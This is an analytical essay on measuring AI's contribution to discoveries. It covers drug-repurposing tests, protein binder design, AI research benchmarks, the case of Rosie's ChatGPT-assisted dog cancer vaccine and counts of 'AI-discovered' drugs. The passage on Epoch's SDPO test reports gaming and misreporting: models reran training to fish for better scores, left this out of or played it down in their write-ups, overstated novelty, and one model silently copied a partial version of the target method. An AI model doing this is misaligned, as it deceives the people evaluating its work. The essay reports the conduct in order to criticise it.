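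Merton also argued that scientists can matter even if every discovery would have come anyway. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and it took about 30 other people, several of them famous, to make the same ones. He was therefore very hard to replace overall, even though others could replace him in each case. An AI that brings hundreds of results forward by a few months each would be in a similar position, but it would get no credit for any of them under a but-for test with a distant deadline.

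### Choosing a comparator

Each of these measures requires an estimate of what would have happened without the AI. Researchers base this estimate on a comparator, and different comparators support different conclusions.

| Comparator | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random or standard selection | Whether the AI's choices beat a cheap rule | Leaves out what skilled people would choose |
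| Experts with equal time and budget | Whether the AI beats skilled people or adds to their work | Costs a lot, and experts vary |
| Conventional software | Whether the AI adds anything to existing tools | Depends on who sets up the software |
| A human answer the model has not seen | Whether the AI can get there alone | The human answer is usually an unusually good one |

Even a crude baseline can change how a result looks. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produced a paper that passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's developers had submitted three papers and one passed. If all three had been average submissions, the chance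 of at least one passing would have been 97%. Writing a complete paper that reviewers took seriously is still a remarkable achievement for a program, but the acceptance adds little to it.

### Leukaemia drugs without a comparison group

The AI co-scientist, the Google system from the cf-PICI test, also proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues restricted it to a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates for leukaemia and chose five to test, favouring drugs that act on several disease processes at once. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

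The oncologists chose five of the AI's 30 candidates to test, and three worked, so the hit rate of three out of five reflects both the AI's and the oncologists' choices. No one reports testing the other 25, so anywhere from 3 to 28 of the AI's 30 candidates might have worked.

Three out of five is also hard to judge, because in their main text Gottweis and colleagues describe no group of drugs chosen without the AI. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, so how impressive the result is depends on what share of plausible candidates pass this kind of test. If half of them pass, five picked at random would include at least three successes half of the time, but if only one in ten passes, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

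Doctors already use binimetinib, the most potent of the three, against melanoma, and an earlier phase 2 trial had found limited benefit in leukaemia patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. The co-scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. That may be a useful idea, but experiments on cell lines don't test it.

A second round came closer to isolating the AI's contribution. Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave it no expert feedback or outside data on which genes cancer cells depend on. Experts then picked three drugs, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line, compared with 180 nanomolar in a line of non-cancerous cells, so there might be a dose that kills the leukaemia and spares healthy cells. But two of the other three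 leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to work there would harm the healthy cells first. The success rate of one in three was lower than the first round's three in five, as would be expected if earlier evidence had helped in the first round, but far too few drugs were tested to show this.

The team also tested seven combinations of drugs that the co-scientist predicted would reinforce each other. The drugs mostly did so in one cell line, but in another, some worked against each other. Here, too, testing a few random pairings of the same drugs would have shown how often they reinforce each other by chance.

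Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the system's hypotheses as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". Such hypotheses are easy to test against a comparison group. The researchers could have drawn five drugs at random from the list, asked other oncologists to pick five more without seeing the AI's ranking, and tested these ten alongside the AI's five without telling the laboratory how each drug was chosen.

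### Experts as the comparator

The co-scientist's work on liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, included a human comparison. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the system how changes in the chemical marks that switch genes on and off might contribute to the scarring. They tested three targets that experts had selected from its top-ranked ideas. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a geneticist and co-author, chose two other targets after reviewing the literature.

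The team tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny liver-like tissues grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, while neither of the two targets Peltz chose worked.

Two successes among the AI's three targets, against none among the other two, is better evidence than that from the leukaemia study, but still weak. If the AI had no skill and two of the five targets happened to be good, both would be among the AI's three 30% of the time.

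The word "other" is a bigger problem, because if Peltz chose after seeing the AI's list, he could not name its targets even if they would have been his own first choices. They might well have been, since Guan and colleagues used the cancer drug vorinostat against one of the AI's two successful targets and cite earlier experiments in which the drug made scar-forming liver cells less active and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics goes further, calling the AI's drugs "all well established to be antifibrotic" in Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*.

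O'Reilly's objection is mainly about novelty and doesn't fully invalidate the comparison. One of Peltz's targets also had experimental support, from two mouse models, yet drugs against it failed in the organoids, so published evidence was evidently not enough to predict which targets would work. The test also wasn't easy to pass, since the team assessed 25 drugs and, apart from the AI's recommendations, the only ones it reports as clearly effective are three it already knew to be antifibrotic.

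It would have been fairer to ask ten liver specialists to rank targets before anyone saw the AI's list. Ideally, the specialists would have had no connection to the project, because Peltz helped to conceive the study and write the paper, and several of his co-authors work for Google's parent company.

In one of two broader comparisons that Gottweis and colleagues report, seven biomedical experts wrote their best guesses for 15 research problems, and the co-scientist's ideas eventually earned higher ratings than theirs. But the ratings came from the system's own tournament, in which AI agents compare ideas, and the experts' best guesses don't show what they would have produced with comparable resources.

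In the other comparison, experts ranked the co-scientist's answers to 11 of those problems against those of three other AI models, without knowing which was which. The co-scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Four systems ranked at random would each average 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight. The comparison also measures only what the co-scientist's agents add to an ordinary language model. Gottweis and colleagues themselves say that the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

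### Separating Claude from its tools

A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target protein, as many drugs must. In 2026, two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed binders for 15 targets. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) stuck to their targets. Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical, based on results in Proteinbase, a public database.

Claude did this with specialist programs that protein designers already use. Some propose a shape, some propose a sequence of amino acids to produce that shape, and some predict whether the result will fit the target. Claude decided where on the target the proteins should attach, which programs to combine, how often to refine the designs and which of them to submit. Adaptyv, one of the two companies that made and tested the proteins, credits Claude with expert-level skill at "orchestrating" these tools. Adaptyv sells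 such tests, so it gains if more people design proteins with AI, but its description seems accurate.

The gap between 26.8% and 10 to 15% therefore has several possible causes besides Claude. One is computing power, since a session covering all the targets could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which few designers can afford. Another is the advice Claude had from about 30,000 tokens of Anthropic's instructions and a collection of papers on protein design. The design programs have also improved, so a database average that includes older designs will understate what they can now do without Claude.

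Computing power may affect the hit rate. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% when it worked on all targets in one session, with a budget of roughly 1,000 chip-hours for each. When it worked on each target separately, with up to 2,500 hours, its hit rate rose to 35.1%. The narrower focus and the two extra targets in the second set may also explain some of the rise.

Public competitions provide a closer comparison, because Adaptyv ran them and counted only the same kind of protein. On a target called RBX1, Mythos Preview, working separately, had a 40% hit rate, compared with 3.7% for the human entrants. Claude's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winner of the competition, which had 245 entries. Anthropic included 15-PGDH, a recent target, so that Claude could not draw on recorded successes. Claude's best binder for it bound about 50 times more tightly than the previous best.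 However, Claude did not beat the best human-designed binder for a Nipah virus protein, and none of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound to the target.

These differences are too large to be luck, so Claude with its tools and chips is better at this than the typical competitor. To find how much Claude itself contributed, someone would have to run the same programs on the same targets for the same number of chip-hours, with standard settings and no Claude. Giving experts the same chip-hours would show whether Claude adds to their skill or replaces it. Anthropic describes neither comparison.

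The study's one clean comparison is between the two Claude models, which had the same tools and budget in the sessions that covered all the targets. In those sessions, Mythos Preview's 26.7% was only about four percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's 22.6%, and with about 400 designs from each, chance could easily produce that gap. Opus 4.8 also found binders for TNFα, a difficult target on which Mythos Preview failed. This is close to the case of the two equivalent tools, so the but-for contribution of Mythos Preview would have been small for a laboratory that already had Opus 4.8.

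The contribution also depends on who is using the tools. Anthropic says that a specialist needs weeks or months for each target, so Claude mostly saves specialists time. Adaptyv recalls that installing a structure prediction program could take hours of debugging. Without Claude, a biologist who would have given up at that stage might have no binders.

### Human answers the model has not seen

A retrospective test, like the one with the cf-PICIs, gets round the missing comparison because people have already reached the result.

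*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The human achievement was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut off their internet access, and asked each to develop a new training method that would outperform it. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

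On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own write-ups would have given a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5's notes describe these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods look newer than they were. Someone who compared only the reported scores would have credited both models with an advance. A comparison is therefore of little use unless people other than the competitors measure the results.

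Epoch set a demanding human benchmark. It chose SDPO because SDPO worked, and most research projects don't produce anything as good. If ten human teams had each received 3,000 chip-hours and the same instructions, their average gain might also have been well below SDPO's. The 15% compares AI with a successful human project, so an AI could score badly while doing as well as a typical researcher.

Newer models that had probably trained on the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of the original. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for "SDPO" and based its method on a partial version of it, without mentioning this in its write-up. Having the idea was evidently not enough to match the original, which weakens the theory that only a lack of original ideas holds AI back, at least on this task.

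Kirgis and colleagues made the human answer even less likely to leak by using unpublished research. They took the central questions of two papers then under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, chips for experiments and full internet access to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

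One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agent completed almost all the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired its own computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, and its early hypotheses resembled the authors'. It then rejected the ambitious ones based on small tests, within about ten hours in one project and fourteen in the other, and never started over. It left more than half of its $3,000 unspent in both projects. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way, except that this agent spent all its money in just over two days.

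Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and also that some of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The scores are so low that bias probably doesn't explain them. A more serious limitation is that the original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. A graduate student with six days and $3,000 might well have had a paper rejected too.

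Both studies measure what the AI can do alone. In the example of the chemists, the AI had no chance of succeeding alone, yet it raised the project's chances from 0.3 to 0.5. If engineering takes up half of a research project, an agent that can do the engineering could be very valuable to a team that supplies the judgment. To measure that value, researchers would have to give the agent to some teams but not others and compare their papers. Neither study did this, so the 15% and the two rejections don't prove that AI contributes little to research.

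### When nobody can run the comparison

Many researchers would reply that a proper comparator is desirable but impractical. Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale laboratory validation "infeasible" because it is slow and costly. For a one-off discovery, a comparison may be impossible even in principle. Now that mathematicians know the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, nobody can test how long they would have taken to find it without the AI.

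The reply is right about large trials and famous theorems. It is less convincing for the leukaemia study. Gottweis and colleagues describe the cell experiments as deliberately simple, and testing ten more drugs would have been enough for a useful comparison. Where even that is impractical, weaker evidence can narrow the range of plausible answers.

Collecting forecasts probably takes the least time and money. Before releasing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what the agents would achieve. The median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix, which did not happen. The leukaemia team could have asked outside oncologists to estimate each drug's chance of success before testing it. If those estimates had averaged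 60%, the three successes out of five would not have been surprising.

Rivals' progress can set an upper limit on how much an AI sped up a discovery. If Mestre's group had already noticed ART's repeats, Claude brought publication forward by at most the time the group still needed to write up its work. When the rivals also used AI, as in the Navier–Stokes case, the limit applies only to one model's contribution, not to that of AI as a whole.

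The age of a problem gives a rough estimate in the other direction. In 1993, the physicist J. Richard Gott suggested that something that has lasted for a given time has about an even chance of lasting at least as long again. By that rule, the unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years, had about an even chance of standing for at least another 80. The rule assumes that nothing else was about to change, but by 2026 several companies had models that could attempt such problems. It is therefore much better for estimating the contribution of AI as a whole than the contribution of OpenAI's model.

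Some fields have a public record of human progress that can serve as a baseline. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. In October 2024, Muon, a new training algorithm from human research, cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Anyone can check how quickly people improved the record before AI systems joined in and whether the pace changed afterwards. But the early improvements were probably the easiest, so a steady pace could hide a growing contribution from AI.

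The same contest shows why the size of an improvement is not enough to judge an AI's contribution. The AI company Prime Intellect set several models to work on it without internet access and found that none produced a fundamentally new method, since the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. A person who knew the literature could have tried the same combinations, but the record doesn't show whether anyone would have, or how soon.

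## Cure: what one patient's recovery can show

The claim that AI cured a patient has three parts: the patient improved, the treatment caused the improvement, and the patient received the treatment because of the AI. An examination can settle the first. The second depends on what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment, and the third depends on whether the patient would have received it without the AI. In medicine, people often forget to ask for these comparisons, because a dying patient's recovery seems to be proof enough.

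The most famous such patient of 2026 was Rosie, a Staffordshire bull terrier and shar pei cross from Sydney with mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. In March, newspapers and social media spread the story that her owner, Paul Conyngham, had used ChatGPT to create a vaccine that shrank her tumours; she had died by late August.

### What happened to Rosie

In *The Rosie Protocol*, a magazine adaptation of his posts on X, Conyngham (2026) recalls noticing the first lumps on his dog Rosie in June 2023. Vets saw her three times over the next eleven months without taking a biopsy. In May 2024 a surgeon removed the growths, and a biopsy showed cancer. *Paul turns to AI to save his dog from terminal cancer* (2025), a University of New South Wales news item, reports that by June 2025 several operations, chemotherapy and immunotherapy had only slowed the disease.

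Conyngham first looked for a drug. Rosie's tumour had a mutation in c-KIT, a gene that drives mast cell cancer in dogs. He used AlphaFold to predict the shape of the mutated protein, then spent two weeks of computing time searching more than a million existing compounds for one that might block it. He found a match, but the company that held the patent refused to supply it.

In August 2025 he turned to a vaccine. A tumour's mutations alter some of its proteins, and fragments of these altered proteins, called neoantigens, can appear on cancer cells but not on healthy ones. A personalized mRNA vaccine carries instructions for making the fragments. The patient's cells make them briefly, and the immune system learns to attack any cell that displays them.

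Rosie had her first injection in December 2025. Three weeks later the cancerous areas swelled, which Conyngham took as a sign that immune cells were entering them. Immune cells can cause such swelling, but so can ordinary tumour growth, and only a tissue sample could have shown which it was. After six weeks two of the areas were shrinking. In March the health magazine POZ (2026) reported that a tumour the size of a tennis ball on her hind leg had shrunk by half.

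The Verge's *Of course the ChatGPT dog cancer vaccine spawned a startup* reports that Gamgee, the company Conyngham later founded, advertises a larger reduction of roughly 75%. The leg tumour may have kept shrinking after March. But if the figure covers all of Rosie's tumours, some of the reduction may be due to surgery, because a surgeon had to remove a mass on her rear that grew despite the treatment.

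Conyngham finished designing a second vaccine, against the cancer that remained, on April 13, but Rosie never received it. Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026), a press release of August 17, states that she went into remission, that the cancer came back after a later operation, and that her story "may have ended". *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), published six days later by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, plainly reports her death and quotes Conyngham as writing that he lost her because the next vaccine could not be made fast enough.

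That explanation assumes the second vaccine would have worked, although the first had failed against one of her tumours. Speed may well have been a problem, but it is impossible to know whether it caused her death.

Rosie improved for some months, though only in some tumours. Conyngham told the newspaper The Australian in March that he was "under no illusion that this is a cure", and he was right. But according to The Verge, he now credits the vaccine with adding years to her life. The vaccine cannot have done so, because she died less than nine months after the first injection.

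The vets' forecast that she had only months to live is weak evidence of how long she would have survived without the vaccine. If they made it when she was diagnosed in 2024, as 新智元 reports, she had already outlived it before anyone thought of a vaccine.

### Who did what

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to try, and running the project | Conyngham |
| Extracting the DNA | Garvan Institute of Medical Research |
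| Sequencing the DNA | Martin Smith's centre at UNSW |
| Modelling the c-KIT protein | AlphaFold, run by Conyngham |
| Choosing the vaccine's targets | Conyngham, with chatbots and standard genetics software |
| Suggesting mRNA | Deborah Burnett, UNSW |
| Designing the mRNA | Conyngham with Gemini and Grok, or UNSW scientists (accounts differ) |
| Making the vaccine | Pall Thordarson's team, UNSW |
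| Finding a trial that could take Rosie | Mari Maeda, Canine Cancer Alliance |
| Giving the treatment | Rachel Allavena's group, University of Queensland |

The choice of targets is the step that could most plausibly be credited to AI. In Roberts's *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, Thordarson says "the really special part of the story" is that someone with no background in biology did this with AI. Smith had hesitated to take on the sequencing because the data are so hard to process, but Conyngham assured him that he could analyse them himself.

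Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026) instead places the "mutation analysis" at Smith's centre, which Bioplatforms Australia helps to fund. Thordarson's account seems more reliable, since he worked on the project and credited someone outside his own university. The two accounts may also be compatible, if the centre listed the mutations and Conyngham chose among them.

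In Conyngham's share of the work, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok helped him plan the steps of the analysis, and established programs carried them out. One program lined up Rosie's DNA against a reference, another compared her tumour with healthy blood to find mutations, and a third predicted which altered fragments her immune system was likely to recognise. Cancer researchers use the same kind of software for human patients.

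The accounts also differ on who designed the mRNA. Conyngham credits Gemini with joining seven neoantigens into one molecule and Grok with making it more stable. The oncologist Justin Stebbing, in an article republished by ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, writes that the university's researchers reviewed the data and designed the molecule. Thordarson's recollection supports Conyngham's account, since he told Roberts that once his team had the design, "we just plugged it into our workflow".

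AlphaFold probably gets too much credit. Its best-documented contribution was to the plan that failed. Conyngham says it modelled c-KIT for the drug that Rosie never received. Stebbing writes that Conyngham also used structure prediction to judge which mutated proteins the immune system might notice, so AlphaFold may have had some part in the vaccine.

### The owner's case for the chatbots

Conyngham says that chatbots let him act "with the power of a research institute", but he does not say that one discovered a treatment. He lists what they didn't do, including sequencing the DNA and making or injecting the vaccine. 新智元 quotes him as saying that he had created new access for Rosie but no new science.

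The details support him. Ma (2026), in *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke*, relays The Australian's account that ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and directed Conyngham to the sequencing centre at UNSW. He learned cancer biology from it, and used it and other chatbots to understand the ethics rules in different Australian states while doing paperwork that he estimates took 120 hours. Thordarson had expected any vaccine to come too late for Rosie, and credits Conyngham's determination and leadership with getting it done in time.

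Rosie probably would not have had this treatment without the chatbots. Her vets had nothing like it to offer, and without the chatbots Conyngham would have had to find a cancer biologist willing to answer his questions every night for months. She also probably would not have had it without Burnett, who suggested mRNA when Conyngham was considering another type of vaccine, or without Maeda, who put him in touch with Allavena. UNSW could make the vaccine but had no process for approving such a trial, and creating one would have taken until mid-2026. Allavena already had an approved trial that could include Rosie.

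Conyngham was also an unusual layman, an electrical and computing engineer who co-founded an AI company. 新智元 reports that he had 17 years of experience in machine learning and that the project took a year's work and $20,000. The chatbots supplied much of the biology he lacked, but he already knew how to handle 300 gigabytes of data. An owner without that background might have been unable to use the same advice.

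### Why the tumours may have shrunk

Some tumours evade attack by triggering a natural brake on T cells, the immune cells that kill diseased cells. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors release this brake and can shrink tumours by themselves. Rosie received one alongside the vaccine. Thordarson told Roberts that this makes it difficult to tell which had the greater effect.

Rosie may have received a third drug. Conyngham calls the treatment "trimodal", and gentic.news' *Non-Biologist Uses ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok to Design Custom mRNA Cancer Vaccine* (2026), an AI-generated summary of his posts, also lists a tyrosine kinase inhibitor. This evidence is weak, but the possibility is worth checking against Rosie's veterinary records, because c-KIT encodes a tyrosine kinase and a drug of this type might have acted directly on the fault driving her cancer.

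Conyngham could reply that other treatments had already been tried. PYMNTS's *One Dog's Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026) quotes his launch post for the company, in which he wrote that "chemo and immunotherapy failed" before he designed the vaccine. This would be a strong argument if the earlier immunotherapy was the same checkpoint inhibitor at a similar dose, but immunotherapy covers many different drugs, and the published accounts don't make clear which one Rosie had.

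Steven Lin, a radiation oncologist at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas who was not involved, raises a possibility that matters more for the AI's credit, which is that mRNA not tailored to the tumour might also have helped. He and his colleagues found that ordinary COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which contain nothing from any tumour, can make tumours more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. Non-specific mRNA also produced tumour responses in their laboratory models. Lin told Roberts that a personalized vaccine might still work better, and that a larger study should test this.

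If Lin's effect explains Rosie's response, the mRNA helped but its targets did not matter. Conyngham could have picked seven fragments at random, or Thordarson's team could have used mRNA left over from another project, and the tumours would still have shrunk. The chatbots would then deserve no credit for the design that made them famous, but they would deserve credit for helping to organize a treatment that worked, including its schedule, which Conyngham says ChatGPT and Gemini helped him plan.

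Chance is a less likely explanation. Rosie's tumours had kept coming back for more than a year and a half, and two of them began to shrink within six weeks of a new treatment. Stebbing warns that mast cell tumours can behave unpredictably, but it seems reasonable to conclude that something in the combination worked.

### What could have separated the vaccine from the drug

A blood test could have given part of the answer. Immunologists can mix a patient's T cells with each of a vaccine's targets and see whether the cells react. If Rosie's T cells ignored the seven fragments before the injections and reacted to them afterwards, the vaccine had at least triggered the intended immune response. Nobody appears to have published such a test. 新智元 reports that T cells and other immune cells were seen attacking the tumour under a microscope, but it gives no source, and a checkpoint inhibitor could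 also cause such an attack.

POZ describes a trial in which 16 patients with pancreatic cancer received a personalized mRNA vaccine, a checkpoint inhibitor and chemotherapy. Eight developed strong T-cell responses to the vaccine's targets, and six of those eight were still free of cancer three years later. Most of the other eight relapsed. The result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the vaccine prevented relapses, because people with healthier immune systems might both respond better to a vaccine and survive longer.

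The tumour that kept growing is another clue. The vaccine could only train T cells to attack cells that carry at least some of the seven mutations, while the checkpoint inhibitor does not depend on them. If the shrinking tumours had the mutations and the growing one lacked them, that would favour the vaccine as the explanation for the shrinkage. Conyngham reports early signs that the growing tumour was genetically different. Almost any two tumours differ genetically, so an outsider would need to know whether these differences involved the vaccine's targets.

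### From The Australian to the OECD

The Australian published its story on March 13, 2026. Within about a week, POZ had published a fairly complete account with most of the important qualifications, including the checkpoint inhibitor, the tumour that did not respond and Conyngham's remark that this was not a cure.

Others were less careful. Ma, reporting for Fortune on March 15, named Thordarson and included his warning that some tumours had not responded, but left out the checkpoint inhibitor. Thordarson posted the same day that he was proud of his team's part, but that a popular thread about Rosie had missed some "nuances". Conyngham had told The Australian that the treatment was not a cure, but on Australian breakfast television he said the team had searched Rosie's DNA "and then developed a cure based on that".

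The story also made the vaccine sound newer than it was. Thordarson had called it the first personalized cancer vaccine designed for a dog, but POZ mentions earlier studies of personalized vaccines for brain cancer in dogs and two mass-produced canine cancer vaccines already on sale. Rosie's may still have been the first personalized cancer vaccine for a dog to use mRNA.

On March 27 Sam Altman posted that he had met Conyngham, who with ChatGPT and other language models had created "an mRNA vaccine protocol to save his dog Rosie". Altman fairly credited competitors' models as well as his own company's, and "protocol" describes the chatbots' role better than "vaccine" would have. But he didn't mention the scientists or the other drug, and "to save his dog" could mean either that Conyngham hoped to save Rosie or that he had saved her.

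OECD's *Australian Techie Uses AI to Develop Cancer Vaccine for Dog* is an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI incidents. It presents a possible cause as an established one, saying that the "AI-assisted intervention led to significant tumor shrinkage". The entry credits Conyngham, ChatGPT and AlphaFold, but does not name any scientist or mention a checkpoint inhibitor.

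The reasons given for including Rosie in the OECD's database are odd. The database is for cases in which AI caused harm, and the entry classifies her recovery as a "positive" harm. The summary is labelled as written by AI, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. But a researcher who counts the database's entries, or a journalist who searches it, could easily assume that the OECD had checked the sentence about tumour shrinkage.

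### A thousand recoveries by chance

Rosie's case became famous because she improved. UNSW had publicized Conyngham's project in June 2025, when he was still looking for a drug, but hardly anyone noticed, according to POZ. If her tumours had kept growing, the chatbots' advice and the scientists' vaccine would have been the same, but few people would have heard of either. This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when people report successes but not failures.

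Suppose 100 million people consult a chatbot about a serious illness, and 1 in 100,000 of them then recovers dramatically for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The illness might fade by itself, an earlier treatment might start to work, or the original diagnosis might have been wrong. That makes 1,000 dramatic recoveries. If they happen over a year, newspapers could run almost three true stories a day about them, even if the chatbot's advice had no effect.

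Now suppose the chatbot is useful and doubles the rate of dramatic recoveries, producing 2,000 stories instead of 1,000. A reader who comes across five of them couldn't tell whether the chatbot was useful. The reader also wouldn't learn about harm. If bad advice led 1 in 10,000 users to delay a treatment that would have saved them, 10,000 people would die, and many of their families would never connect the death with a chatbot.

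To measure the effect of asking a chatbot, researchers would have to count everyone who asked one, including those who got worse, and compare them with similar people who didn't. The fairest way is to choose at random who uses one. Collecting more success stories doesn't help, because they contain no information about the people they leave out.

The example only partly fits Rosie's case. Very few owners have commissioned an mRNA vaccine for a dog, so her response was not the one lucky result among millions of attempts. Selection played a bigger role in which tumour got attention. Rosie had several, and the headline and later Gamgee's advertisement featured the one that shrank most, while the one that grew had to be surgically removed.

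### Trials with a comparison group

Personalized mRNA vaccines have done well in human trials that can separate the vaccine's effect from that of the drug given with it. In one trial, 157 patients with advanced melanoma received either the checkpoint inhibitor Keytruda alone or Keytruda with a personalized vaccine from Moderna and Merck. Because both groups received Keytruda, it cannot explain a difference in their outcomes. According to POZ, the vaccine group's risk of recurrence or death was 49% lower at five years.

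A larger trial confirmed the benefit in October 2026. Cara (2026) reports in *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* that 82% of the vaccinated patients were still free of cancer after two years, and that they were substantially less likely to relapse than patients who received only the immunotherapy drug.

These results make it more plausible that Rosie's vaccine had an effect, but they don't settle the question. POZ notes that such vaccines seem to work best at preventing a recurrence, by clearing stray cancer cells after surgeons have removed the tumour, whereas Rosie's was supposed to shrink large tumours that were still there.

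The melanoma trials also show little about AI's contribution. Machine-learning programs usually choose the targets for such vaccines, up to 34 per patient in this case. But the comparison group received no vaccine, so the trials measure what the whole vaccine adds, not how much of the benefit comes from the programs' choices. Measuring that would require giving some patients a vaccine with targets chosen by a simple rule, or mRNA that matches no tumour, which would also answer Lin's question.

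Gamgee has started a trial in Australia with UNSW and the University of Queensland, and 新智元 reports that the trial has 30 dogs. Thordarson says the trial aims to test whether the approach can be delivered safely and consistently. Gamgee says the dogs receive the vaccine for free and does not mention a comparison group.

Without a control group, the trial could have the same problem as Rosie's case in all 30 dogs. Suppose a checkpoint inhibitor alone shrinks tumours in 20% of dogs and adding the vaccine raises this to 40%. If all 30 dogs get both, about 12 will improve, but six of those would have improved on the inhibitor alone. If Gamgee gave the vaccine to half the dogs, it could expect six improvements with the vaccine and three without. That would be better but still not conclusive, because even a useless vaccine would produce a gap of three or more, in either direction, about a quarter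 of the time. Blood tests for T cells that recognize each dog's targets would be useful from the first dog onwards.

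## What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Some people would call Rosie's vaccine AI-discovered because software helped choose its targets, while others would object that scientists suggested mRNA and made the vaccine. People disagree in the same way about drugs in human trials, and no official body settles the question. IntuitionLabs (2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, does not classify them by whether a company used AI to find them. In Human Progress' *How AI uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases*, Charlotte Deane of the University of Oxford notes that the term has no definition yet and that every example so far has involved a lot of human work.

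"AI-discovered" has at least five meanings. AI may have picked the target, generated the molecule, ranked existing molecules by how promising they looked, or found a new use for an old drug. In the loosest sense, the company behind the drug uses AI somewhere in its work. Six drugs show how much these meanings differ:

| Drug | What the software did | Was the target known? | Stage in December 2026 |
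|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (lung scarring) | Ranked targets, then generated molecules | Known protein, untested in this disease | Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis) | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds | Yes | Under FDA review |
| GB-0895 (asthma) | Improved an antibody | Yes | Phase 3 |
| DSP-1181 (obsessive-compulsive disorder) | Helped to design the molecule | Yes | Dropped after phase 1 |
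| Halicin (bacterial infections) | Ranked existing molecules | The search did not use one | Apparently never tested in people |
| Baricitinib (COVID-19) | Suggested a new use | Yes, from arthritis | Approved for this use in 2022 |

### From 15 drugs to 173

The anonymous website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts a drug only if AI chose or designed both the target and the molecule, so on November 25, 2026, it listed one drug in phase 3, rentosertib. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* includes drugs developed with AI at any step and lists at least three in phase 3 or beyond. An earlier analysis by the consulting firm BCG, *AI Drug Discovery*, even counted drugs of the same type as zasocitinib as "AI-derived".

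Totals for all stages vary more. CAS, a chemical information service, once put the number of AI drugs in clinical development at 15. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 75 drugs from "AI-native" biotech companies, which have built their research around AI, had entered trials since 2015. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm, counted 117 drugs from 63 companies. IntuitionLabs also cites two publications that put the number above 173 in early 2026.

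Part of this growth is real, because companies keep starting trials. But one count covers drugs from "AI-native" companies and the other covers "AI-enabled" drugs, so the difference between 75 and 173 does not measure progress. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies apply the label unevenly and that some of the outcome data come from the companies themselves.

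### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has the best claim to being called an AI-discovered drug. Insilico Medicine designed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. The company's own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), describes how software contributed to both the target and the molecule.

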